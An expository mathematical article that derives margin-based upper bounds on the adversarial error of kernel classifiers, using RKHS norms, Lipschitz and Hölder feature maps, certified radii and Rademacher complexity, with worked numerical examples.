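# Bounding adversarial classification error with margins and the RKHS norm of a learned kernel classifier

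## Adversarial error, kernels, norms and margins

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, which we label +1 and −1. Most use a function f that takes an input x (a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image) and returns a real number, called the score, whose sign is the prediction. The prediction for an example with label y is correct when y and f(x) have the same sign, which means y f(x) is positive.

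Changes to an image that no person would notice can flip the prediction of even an accurate neural network. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. They can test a classifier by attacking it as hard as possible and measuring how often it fails, or they can prove a limit on how often it can fail against any attack of a given size. Kernel classifiers are much easier to analyse than deep networks, and proving such a limit for them takes little more than the scores on the training examples and the classifier's norm, which measures its length as a vector. Both are available once training ends.

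### Adversarial error

Suppose that examples (x, y) come from some fixed but unknown distribution, and that the training set consists of n independent draws from it. The ordinary error of f is the probability that a fresh draw has y f(x) < 0. To get the adversarial error, let an adversary add a perturbation δ to the input before the classifier sees it, and count the example as an error if any permitted δ would do the damage:

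err(f, ε) = P( some δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε makes y f(x + δ) < 0 ).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates, and ε is the perturbation budget, the greatest length the adversary may use. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 gives a perturbation of l2 length about 0.55, the same as changing a single coordinate by about 0.55. The same budget therefore allows either a faint change to the whole image or a conspicuous change to one pixel. At ε = 0 the adversarial error equals the ordinary error, and it cannot decrease as ε grows.

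Adversarial error can be much larger than ordinary error. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the true label is the sign of x, the classifier f(x) = x has zero ordinary error. But a perturbation of up to ε can push any input closer to 0 than ε across zero, so the classifier's adversarial error is ε, which is 10% at a budget of 0.1 and 50% at a budget of 0.5. An input that crosses zero belongs to the other class, yet the definition still judges the classifier by the old label. The definition therefore makes sense only for budgets too small to change an input's true label.

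Computing the adversarial error exactly is usually infeasible, because it requires determining, for each example, whether any δ in a ball is harmful. Instead, people run a particular attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful δ, and report the classifier's accuracy under that attack. Any example for which the attack finds a harmful δ counts towards the adversarial error, but the attack may miss a harmful δ that exists. Accuracy under an attack can therefore overestimate robustness but, sampling noise aside, cannot underestimate it.

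The overestimate has sometimes been large. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-attacked five published defences for image classifiers. In several cases they used a method that estimates a good direction from the scores at randomly shifted inputs, without using the classifier's gradients. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% in its original kind of evaluation to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. The exception was adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs. Its accuracy was 47% originally and "below 47%" in the new evaluation. These experiments limited the largest change to any one pixel rather than the l2 length of the perturbation, but the same reasoning applies to both. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, still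 judged that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences.

An upper bound on the adversarial error may instead be far too pessimistic, even useless, but a stronger attack cannot invalidate it.

### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel K is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number, which one can usually read as a similarity. It must be symmetric, and it must be positive definite: for any finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the products cᵢ cⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. *Large-scale Kernel Methods and Applications to Lifelong Robot Learning* (2019) lists the usual examples:

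- the linear kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′
- the polynomial kernel, K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)^d
- the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets the distance over which two inputs still count as similar

Positive definiteness looks like a technicality, but it guarantees that K is an inner product in disguise. For every such K there is a feature map Φ, which sends each input to a vector in some Hilbert space (a vector space, possibly of infinite dimension, in which lengths and angles make sense), such that

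K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

For the polynomial kernel with d = 2 and a single-number input, Φ(x) = (x², √2·x, 1). Multiplying out Φ(x)·Φ(x′) gives x²x′² + 2xx′ + 1, which is (xx′ + 1)². For the Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but we don't need to write them down because every calculation below uses only values of K.

The functions that matter here are those that are linear in the features. They form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel, and each kernel has exactly one. Two properties pin it down, as *Learning PSD-valued functions using kernel sums-of-squares* (2021) sets out. For every input x, the function K(x, ·), which compares x with everything else, belongs to the space. And for every f in the space,

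f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, with Φ(x) = K(x, ·).

The second property is the reproducing property, which makes the value of a function at a point equal to an inner product between two vectors, one for the classifier and one for the input. A curved decision boundary among the original inputs therefore becomes a hyperplane through the origin among the feature vectors. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of f in this space. With the linear kernel, f(x) = w·x and ‖f‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

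### Computing the norm

A vector with infinitely many coordinates does not sound like something whose length one can compute. It is computable because of the form that training gives to f. Kernel methods typically look for the function that best trades a small loss on the training data against a small norm, and a classical result, the representer theorem, guarantees that the solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs:

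f(x) = α₁ K(x₁, x) + … + αₙ K(xₙ, x).

So n numbers describe the classifier completely, however large the feature space. The squared length of f is ⟨f, f⟩. Expanding this product gives one term αᵢ αⱼ ⟨Φ(xᵢ), Φ(xⱼ)⟩ for every pair of training inputs, and each of those inner products is a kernel value. Hence

‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = αᵀKα,

where K now also stands for the kernel matrix, the n-by-n table of kernel values on the training inputs. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, use the same formula, along with a closed form for one important special case. If f must hit every training label exactly, and among all functions that do so we take the one with the smallest norm, the coefficients are α = K⁻¹y.

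Two training points are enough to see the formula at work. Let the kernel be Gaussian with σ = 1, so that K(x, x) = 1 for every input, and let x₁ and x₂ lie about 1.18 apart, which makes K(x₁, x₂) = 0.5. Give x₁ the label +1 and x₂ the label −1. Solving for the coefficients gives α = (2, −2). As a check, f(x₁) = 2·1 − 2·0.5 = 1 and f(x₂) = 2·0.5 − 2·1 = −1, as required. The squared norm has four terms:

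αᵀKα = 2·2·1 + 2·(−2)·0.5 + (−2)·2·0.5 + (−2)·(−2)·1 = 4 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 4,

so ‖f‖ = 2. The kernel matrix in the middle matters. The plain squared length of the coefficient vector is 8, which is the wrong answer, because it ignores the fact that the two kernel functions overlap and partly cancel.

If the points are moved closer together, to a distance of about 0.46, then K(x₁, x₂) = 0.9. The coefficients grow to (10, −10), the squared norm to 20, and the norm to about 4.5. The labels and scores of the two points are unchanged, but f has to rise from −1 to 1 over a shorter distance. If both points are instead labeled +1 at this distance, the coefficients are about 0.53 each and the norm is only 1.03. A large norm therefore indicates that the function changes quickly somewhere, which an adversary can exploit.

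### Margins

The margin of f on an example (x, y) is y f(x), the label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is correct, but its size alone does not measure how robust the prediction is to perturbation. For a kernel classifier, doubling every αᵢ replaces f with 2f. This doubles every margin but does not change the sign of the score at any input, perturbed or not, so the adversarial error stays the same at every budget.

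What gives the trick away is that the norm doubles too. Dividing by it yields the normalised margin,

y f(x) / ‖f‖,

which is the same for f, 2f and 100f. It also has a geometric meaning. In the feature space, the normalised margin is the distance from Φ(x) to the hyperplane where the score is zero, with a plus sign if Φ(x) lies on the correct side. For a Gaussian kernel every feature vector has length 1, so no normalised margin can exceed 1. In the two-point example both raw margins equal 1 whether the points are far apart or close together, but the normalised margins are 0.5 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second. The raw margins miss the difference between a roomy separation and a tight one.

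One number per example is too much to carry around, so margin theory condenses them. The empirical margin error at a threshold t is the fraction of training examples whose margin lies below t. Say that ten training examples have the normalised margins

0.45, 0.40, 0.38, 0.31, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.10.

At threshold 0, the empirical margin error is 10%, the ordinary training error, because only the last example is misclassified. It rises to 30% at threshold 0.1 and 50% at 0.25. Counting raw margins gives the same results if the threshold is multiplied by ‖f‖. For example, if ‖f‖ = 2, a normalised threshold of 0.25 becomes a raw threshold of 0.5, and the same five examples fall below it.

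### The shape of the bound

The adversarial error of a kernel classifier is at most the sum of an empirical margin error and a complexity term. The empirical margin error is the share of training examples whose margin falls below a threshold. This threshold includes the margin that an adversary with budget ε could remove, plus some slack for generalizing from the sample to the population. The complexity term grows with the classifier's RKHS norm and shrinks as the number of training examples rises.

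The bound needs both the count and the norm. The count alone would favour classifiers that memorise the training set. With a Gaussian kernel, some function in the RKHS fits any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs, so a good training score alone does not show that a classifier will do well on new inputs. Older theory measured the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, but that number is infinite for a class like this one. Margin bounds avoid this problem, which is the reason *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives for their importance. These bounds depend on the norm of the classifier that achieved the margins, not on the size of the whole space.

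Everything on the right-hand side comes from the training data, so the bound requires no attack or held-out test set. After training the classifier, one computes αᵀKα and counts margins to get an upper bound on the error that any adversary within the budget could cause on fresh examples. The guarantee covers all functions in the RKHS at once, so it still applies to a classifier chosen after looking at the data. It assumes that the fresh examples come from the same distribution as the training set, and it has a failure probability η, the chance that the training set is so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

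The bound in this form comes from Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*. They were mainly interested in deep networks, for which the RKHS norm has no computable formula, and the bound takes up about a page plus a proof in an appendix. Margin bounds for kernel methods were already well established, and Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that they follow the standard argument in *Theory of classification*, a survey by Boucheron, Bousquet and Lugosi (2005). Setting ε = 0 gives the usual margin bound. They added the adversary, which took little extra work because the norm that already governs the complexity term also limits how fast the score can change.

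## How the norm limits what a perturbation can do

An adversary can change the input but not the classifier, so a perturbation can affect the score ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ only by moving the feature vector Φ(x). For any two inputs x and x′, the reproducing property gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ − ⟨f, Φ(x′)⟩ = ⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Hence

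|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

This step brings the adversary into the error bound, and Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, treats it as folklore. The norm ‖f‖ depends on the classifier but not on the perturbation, while the other factor, the feature displacement, depends only on the kernel and the two inputs.

In the earlier two-point classifier, K(x₁, x₂) was 0.5, the labels were opposite, and the norm was 2. The feature vectors are √(1 + 1 − 2·0.5) = 1 apart, so the inequality allows the scores to differ by at most 2. They differ by exactly 2, because they are 1 and −1. When the points move closer and K(x₁, x₂) rises to 0.9, the distance between the feature vectors falls to 0.45 and the norm rises to 4.47, but their product is still 2. The inequality is exact in both cases because f points along Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₂). If both points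 have the label +1 and K(x₁, x₂) is still 0.9, the norm is 1.03 and the inequality allows a difference of 0.46, although the two scores are equal. The inequality tends to be loose for real classifiers too, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes limits drawn in feature space as "often over-conservative".

### Lipschitz continuity, not a Lipschitz gradient

Suppose the distance between the feature vectors of two inputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. Then f is Lipschitz with constant L‖f‖, so a perturbation of length ε changes the score by at most L‖f‖ε. Bietti and colleagues use a kernel whose feature map is non-expansive, meaning L = 1, so ‖f‖ is itself a Lipschitz constant of f.

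They call this property smoothness, but in optimisation a smooth function is usually one with a Lipschitz gradient. Neither property implies the other. The function |x| is Lipschitz but has no gradient at 0, while x² has a Lipschitz gradient but becomes arbitrarily steep. The argument here requires only a limit on how fast the score changes. Where f has a gradient, L‖f‖ also bounds the gradient's length. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) calls relying on the norm for this purpose "quick but primitive".

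Rescaling the kernel to make L = 1 does not change the limit on how much a perturbation can move the score. Dividing the kernel by L² shortens every feature vector by a factor of L, which makes the feature map non-expansive, but it also increases the norm of the same function f by a factor of L. The product of the Lipschitz constant and the norm therefore stays the same.

### How far the feature vector moves

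Expanding the squared length of Φ(x) − Φ(x′) leaves only kernel values:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

Let x′ be at distance ε from x. For the linear kernel, the right-hand side is ‖x − x′‖², so the displacement is exactly ε.

For the polynomial kernel, the displacement also depends on where x is. With d = 2 and a single-number input, the squared displacement is (x − x′)²·((x + x′)² + 2). Moving from 0 to 0.5 gives a displacement of 0.75, whereas moving from 10 to 10.5 gives about 10.3. No single Lipschitz constant holds on the whole line, but √(4R² + 2) works if the inputs lie between −R and R. This restriction is minor for images because pixel values have a fixed range.

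The Gaussian kernel has K(x, x) = 1 everywhere, and the displacement is

√(2(1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²))).

Since 1 − exp(−t) is at most t, this distance is at most ε/σ. The kernel is always positive, so the angle between the two unit feature vectors is less than 90° and the distance never exceeds √2.

The Laplacian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), differs from the Gaussian in that the distance is not squared. Its displacement is √(2(1 − exp(−ε/σ))), which is close to √(2ε/σ) for small ε. With σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the displacement is about 0.10 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.44 for the Laplacian. Reducing ε a hundredfold also reduces the Gaussian displacement a hundredfold, but reduces the Laplacian displacement only about tenfold.

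The Laplacian feature map is not Lipschitz, because the ratio of √ε to ε grows without limit as ε goes to zero. A trained Laplacian classifier may still be Lipschitz, since each K(xᵢ, ·) has slope at most 1/σ and a finite weighted sum of them therefore has some Lipschitz constant. But the norm doesn't bound this constant. Take two points 0.001 apart, with σ = 5, and let f be the difference of their feature vectors, rescaled to norm 1. This f changes by 0.02 between the two points, an average slope of 20. Bringing the points closer together makes the slope as large as we like while the norm remains 1.

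### What makes a feature map Lipschitz

A small move barely reduces similarity under the Gaussian kernel, because its peak at zero distance is rounded. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak, so similarity near zero distance falls at a constant rate from the start.

A continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′ equals its value at zero distance times an average of waves, cos(w·(x − x′)), over some distribution of frequencies w. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* that the feature map of such a kernel is Lipschitz exactly when the mean of ‖w‖² is finite. If the kernel equals 1 at zero distance, the squared distance between the features of x and x′ is the average of 2(1 − cos(w·(x − x′))). Since 1 − cos t is at most t²/2, this cannot exceed the average of (w·(x − x′))². The smallest Lipschitz constant is then the square root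 of the largest mean square frequency in any one direction, which is also the square root of the kernel's greatest curvature at its peak.

For the Gaussian kernel, the frequencies have variance 1/σ² in every direction, and the constant is exactly 1/σ. For the Laplacian kernel, they follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces very high frequencies so often that their mean square is infinite.

The Matérn kernels have a width σ and a smoothness parameter ν, and range from the Laplacian kernel at ν = ½ to the Gaussian as ν → ∞. Their frequencies follow a Student distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom, which has finite variance only if ν > 1. In that case, Reverdi and colleagues obtain the Lipschitz constant √(ν/(ν − 1))/σ, which is √3/σ at ν = 3/2 and falls towards the Gaussian's 1/σ as ν increases. Below ν = 1, the displacement shrinks only in proportion to ε^ν. At ν = 1, the feature map fails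 to be Lipschitz by a logarithmic factor.

Feature displacement for σ = 5 (the linear kernel has no width):

| Length of perturbation | Linear | Gaussian | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Choosing a larger σ may do little to make a Gaussian classifier more robust, because the norm can rise with σ. For two points at distance 1 with opposite labels, fitted exactly as before, the norm is 2.25 when σ = 1 and 10.05 when σ = 5. Dividing each norm by its σ gives Lipschitz constants of 2.25 and 2.01. Any function that goes from −1 to 1 over a distance of 1 needs a constant of at least 2, so no other choice of σ could lower it much further.

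### Conditions for other kernels

Many kernels do not depend on x − x′ alone, and some have inputs that are not lists of numbers. For these we need Hölder continuity, which is more general. A function is α-Hölder if the distance between any two outputs is at most a constant times the distance between their inputs raised to the power α. Lipschitz continuity is the case α = 1, and the square-root behaviour of the Laplacian feature map is the case α = ½.

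Fiedler shows that if K is α-Hölder in each argument with constant C, then every f in the RKHS is α/2-Hölder with constant √(2C)‖f‖. The exponent halves because the kernel controls the squared displacement in feature space. For a Lipschitz kernel, the theorem therefore guarantees only that f is ½-Hölder. The Laplacian kernel has C = 1/σ, so the theorem limits the displacement to √(2ε/σ), which is nearly exact for small ε. The bound is looser for the Gaussian kernel: with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, it is 0.35, more than three times the true displacement of 0.10. Fiedler leaves open how conservative such constants are in general.

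One can guarantee Lipschitz functions by building the kernel from Lipschitz feature maps. Fiedler considers kernels that average the inner products of a family of feature maps, and proves that if every map has Lipschitz constant at most L, then every f has constant at most L‖f‖. (The same holds with Hölder constants.) The waves that make up a Gaussian kernel fail this condition because their frequencies have no upper limit. Reverdi and colleagues require only that the mean square of the Lipschitz constants be finite. This covers the Gaussian kernel but gives a loose constant, √(2d)/σ for inputs with d coordinates. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, that is 78 times the exact value of 1/σ.

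Fiedler's October 2023 preprint also presents a condition as necessary and sufficient when it is only necessary. The condition is that K(x, x′) is a sum of products fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x′) in which one constant bounds the Hölder constants of all the fᵢ. At a step that requires an upper bound, the proof replaces a sum of absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares, which is smaller. The Wiener kernel, K(x, x′) = min(x, x′) for inputs between 0 and 1, is a counterexample. It is a sum of products of sine waves whose slopes never exceed √2, but its squared displacement is x + x′ − 2 min(x, x′) = |x − x′|, so the feature map is only ½-Hölder. Requiring the squares of the Hölder constants to have a finite sum makes the condition sufficient.

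### The neural tangent kernel

Even a kernel that seems well behaved can have a feature map that is not Lipschitz. The neural tangent kernel describes very wide neural networks whose weights change very little during training. Such a network behaves like a kernel classifier whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, taken at their initial values. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) studies this kernel for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u.

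They proved that the feature map is not Lipschitz for a network with one hidden layer, even when all inputs have length 1. For two such inputs at an angle θ (in radians), the kernel is

K = 2 cos θ · (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π,

and for small θ the squared displacement is about 2θ/π. A perturbation of length 0.01 moves the feature vector by 0.081, and one of length 0.0001 moves it by 0.008, which is 80 times the length of the perturbation. As with the Laplacian kernel, the RKHS contains functions of norm 1 with Lipschitz constants as large as one likes.

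This happens because the gradient with respect to a first-layer weight includes the slope of the ReLU, which jumps between 0 and 1 when the unit turns on or off. If the input rotates by an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the randomly initialised units switch, and each switch changes the features by a fixed amount, however small the rotation. The squared displacement therefore grows in proportion to θ rather than θ². If only the last layer trains, the features are the outputs of the units, which change continuously. Bietti and Mairal note that this simpler kernel is non-expansive, so a perturbation of size 0.01 moves its feature vector by at most 0.01.

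What survives for the full kernel is a weaker guarantee:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖)·‖x − x′‖) + 2‖x − x′‖.

At ε = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, this limit is 0.12, while the true value is 0.081. For convolutional networks with n layers, they prove a similar limit, but the coefficient of the square-root term can grow like n^(5/4). They also computed feature distances between handwritten digits and slightly deformed copies, using networks with two convolutional layers. The distances grew faster for the neural tangent kernel, roughly as a square root, than for the last-layer kernel, where growth was roughly linear.

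Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation removes the problem. For softplus, log(1 + exp(u)), Bietti and Mairal calculate a Lipschitz constant of about 1.75 on inputs of length 1. However, the RKHS of the ReLU version approximates Lipschitz functions at a faster rate than that of the last-layer kernel. One limit on applying these results to trained networks is that a network of finite width does not belong to the RKHS of the limiting kernel. Bietti and Mairal suggest that this mismatch may itself be a source of adversarial vulnerability.

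### The certified radius at one input

With a limit on displacement, we can certify individual predictions. The sign of the score at x cannot change unless the perturbation moves the score by at least |f(x)|. It can move the score by at most ‖f‖ times the displacement, so the prediction is safe as long as the displacement stays below

m = |f(x)| / ‖f‖.

This is the normalised margin if the prediction is correct. The guarantee holds with certainty and requires no assumption about where x came from, but it only ensures that the prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can also be stable.

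If the feature map is Lipschitz with constant L, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the prediction. For a Gaussian kernel, this certified radius is σm. Solving the exact displacement formula for ε gives a slightly larger radius, σ√(−2 ln(1 − m²/2)). Since m cannot exceed 1 for this kernel, the norm cannot certify a radius greater than about 1.18σ for any classifier.

A classifier with several classes has one score function per class. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) gives the standard Lipschitz radius, which divides the gap between the top score and each other score by the sum of their Lipschitz constants and takes the smallest result. If the score functions all belong to one RKHS, one can divide by L times the norm of the difference between the two functions instead of L times the sum of their norms. The norm of the difference is never larger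 than the sum of the norms and can be much smaller.

If the feature map is Hölder, so that a perturbation of size ε moves an input's features by at most Cε^α, the certified radius is (m/C)^(1/α). When α = ½, the radius is proportional to m², so it shrinks quickly near the decision boundary. With σ = 5 and m = 0.3, the radius is about 1.5 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.23 for the Laplacian. With m = 0.03, the radii are 0.15 and 0.00225.

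Those figures compare the kernels at equal m, which is unfair to the Laplacian because the same data can give it larger normalised margins. For the earlier pair of points at distance 1 with opposite labels, with σ = 5, the normalised margins are 0.10 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.30 with the Laplacian. By symmetry, both classifiers have their boundary halfway between the points, so the true distance from each point to the boundary is 0.5. The radius certified by the norm is 0.498 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.232 with the Laplacian. The Laplacian's larger margins make up for much of its faster displacement, but its certified radius is still less than half the true distance.

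On real data, nobody knows in advance how far an input is from the decision boundary, but that distance can be bounded above and below. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) did this for Gaussian-kernel classifiers trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set. A theorem gave a lower bound, for each input, on the smallest change that flips the decision, and an attack that searched for a point on the decision boundary gave an upper bound.

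## The bound and its proof

A certified radius applies to a single input, but the adversarial error depends on all the inputs that might arrive. Bounding it means estimating how often a new example's margin is too small to rule out misclassification under a perturbation of length ε. The training examples give a biased estimate of this frequency, because f was trained to do well on them. Most of the proof bounds this bias.

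Write Mₙ(f, t) for the empirical margin error of f at threshold t, and M(f, t) for the probability that a fresh example has y f(x) < t. Let B̄ be the root mean square length of the training examples' feature vectors, so that

B̄² = (K(x₁, x₁) + … + K(xₙ, xₙ)) / n.

For the Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels, scaled to equal 1 at zero distance, B̄ is always 1.

Proposition 1 of Bietti and colleagues assumes a non-expansive feature map and a budget ε chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set, every f in the RKHS and every γ > 0 satisfy

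err(f, ε) ≤ Mₙ(f, γ + 2ε‖f‖) + O( ‖f‖B̄/(γ√n) + √(log(C/η)/n) ),

where C = (1 + 4(log₂‖f‖)²) · (1 + 4(log₂(1/γ))²).

The O(…) stands for a constant factor that depends on neither the classifier nor the data. The threshold contains the slack γ and twice ε‖f‖, the margin an adversary can remove. The factor of two comes from the last step of the proof. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, but more training examples then count as errors. C has little effect on the bound, since with a norm of 1,000 and γ = 1 it is 398 and adds about 6 to the logarithm.

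If the feature map has a Lipschitz constant L other than 1, the same statement holds with Lε in place of ε.

The proof starts with a simpler problem, where λ and γ are fixed before any data is seen. Here λ is a limit on the norm and γ is a slack, and the only classifiers allowed are those with ‖f‖ ≤ λ.

### From an adversarial mistake to a small margin

Suppose some perturbation δ of length at most ε makes y f(x + δ) negative. Between x and x + δ the score moves by at most λε, so the margin at x, before the attack, must already have been below λε. Therefore

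err(f, ε) ≤ M(f, λε).

In the earlier example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and f(x) = x, the norm under the linear kernel is 1, and both sides of the bound equal ε. Usually the right-hand side is larger, because many examples with a margin below λε are safe in practice.

The rest of the proof does not involve the adversary. It estimates how often an unperturbed margin falls below a fixed number, and this estimate is valid for any kernel, whether or not its feature map is Lipschitz. At ε = 0, the bound therefore holds without any condition on the feature map.

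Without a Lipschitz feature map, the number λε in this step is wrong. The right number is λω(ε), where ω(ε) is the greatest distance that a perturbation of length at most ε can move any feature vector. For the Laplacian kernel with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, ω is 0.44, compared with 0.10 for the Gaussian. The rest of the proof then goes through with the larger threshold. Take the ten normalised margins listed earlier, 0.45 down to −0.10. Three of them lie below 0.10 and nine lie below 0.44, so the same margins would give a count of 30% with the Gaussian kernel and 90% with the Laplacian, before adding any slack. (A Laplacian classifier trained on the same data would have different margins, often larger ones.)

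Some kernels have no useful ω. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 or more has no finite ω unless the inputs, including the perturbed ones, stay within a fixed range. An extreme case is the kernel that equals 1 when its inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input moves its feature vector by √2, but no normalised margin can exceed 1, so every training example falls below the threshold and the bound is vacuous for every positive budget.

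### A ramp in place of a step

Counting margins below λε amounts to averaging a step function, which is 1 below λε and 0 from there on. A step function is awkward because a tiny change in the scores can switch many examples from 0 to 1 at once. Bietti and colleagues replace it with a ramp. As a function of the margin, the ramp φ

- equals 1 up to λε,
- falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between λε and λε + γ,
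- equals 0 from λε + γ onwards.

Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ. It lies above the step at λε and below the step at λε + γ. If A(f) is the average of φ over the population and Aₙ(f) its average over the training set, then

M(f, λε) ≤ A(f) and Aₙ(f) ≤ Mₙ(f, λε + γ).

On the ten example margins, with norm 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.15, the step at 0.1 counts three examples and the step at 0.25 counts five. The ramp gives full weight to the three lowest margins, 0.67 to the margin of 0.15, and 0.2 to the margin of 0.22, for an average of 39%. The proof requires only Aₙ(f), so the bound can use this average instead of the 50% count, which makes it slightly better.

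This technique predates the adversarial bound. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, derived error bounds from general Lipschitz functions of the margin, which include the ramp.

### Comparing the sample with the population

It remains to show that A(f) is not much larger than Aₙ(f). For a single f chosen before seeing the data, this follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Except with probability η, an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by at most √(ln(1/η)/(2n)), which is about 0.015 for 10,000 examples and η = 1%.

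The trained classifier is not such an f. Training searches a huge class for a function that looks good on this particular sample, and the winner may look good partly by luck. The proof therefore bounds the worst gap over the whole class,

Z = sup over ‖f‖ ≤ λ of [A(f) − Aₙ(f)].

Whatever f the training procedure picks from the class, its gap is at most Z.

Replacing one training example changes every Aₙ(f), and therefore Z, by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, a quantity that depends this little on each example is rarely far from its mean. With probability at least 1 − η, Z exceeds its expected value by at most √(ln(1/η)/(2n)), the same bound as for a single function.

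To bound the expected value, imagine another sample of n fresh examples. A(f) is the expected average of φ over this imaginary sample, so the expected value of Z is at most the expected worst gap between the averages on the two samples. That gap is a sum of n differences, one for each pair of examples. Both members of a pair come from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged, and an exchange just reverses the sign of the difference. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Separating the two samples again leaves two copies of the same quantity:

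E[Z] ≤ 2 · E sup (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ φ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

This argument, called symmetrisation, replaces the unknown population with coin flips. The quantity on the right has a name. For a class F of functions and n inputs, the Rademacher complexity is

R(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ),

where the expectation is over the signs. It measures how closely the best function in the class can match pure noise on these inputs. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because a function fixed in advance matches random signs no better than chance. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity at least 1.

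### Removing the ramp

The right-hand side still contains φ. Here the slope matters: by the contraction lemma, applying a function with slope at most 1/γ to every score multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, *lecture 10*, prove the lemma one random sign at a time. Hold every sign but the last fixed, and let u(f) be the part of the sum that those signs determine. Write a and a′ for the margins of two functions f and f′ on the last example. Averaging over the last sign gives half of

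sup over f and f′ of [u(f) + u(f′) + φ(a) − φ(a′)].

The difference φ(a) − φ(a′) is at most |a − a′|/γ. Swapping f and f′ leaves u(f) + u(f′) unchanged and flips the sign of a − a′, so the supremum is the same with or without the absolute value. The expression then splits back into the average over a random sign, with a/γ in place of φ(a). Repeating the step for the other signs removes φ from every term.

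The labels can also be removed, because each product sᵢyᵢ is itself a fair random sign, and so replacing yᵢ f(xᵢ) with f(xᵢ) does not change the expectation. This leaves 1/γ times the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions with norm at most λ.

### The complexity of an RKHS ball

For a general class, computing this complexity can be hard. For a ball in an RKHS the calculation takes a few lines, because every score is an inner product. The sum inside the supremum is

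(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ) = ⟨f, v⟩, with v = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ Φ(xᵢ).

Among vectors f of length at most λ, the largest inner product with v belongs to the one that points along v, and it equals λ‖v‖. The complexity is therefore λ times the expected length of v. The mean of a random length is at most the square root of its mean square, and the mean square expands into kernel values:

E‖v‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ E[sᵢsⱼ] K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

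When i and j differ, sᵢsⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and averages to zero. When they are equal, sᵢsⱼ is 1. Only the diagonal of the kernel matrix survives, and

R ≤ λ · √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) / n = λB̄/√n.

The number of input coordinates and the dimension of the feature space don't appear in this limit, so it works equally well when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 examples, the functions of norm at most 1 have complexity at most 0.01. A function would need a much larger norm to fit random labels well.

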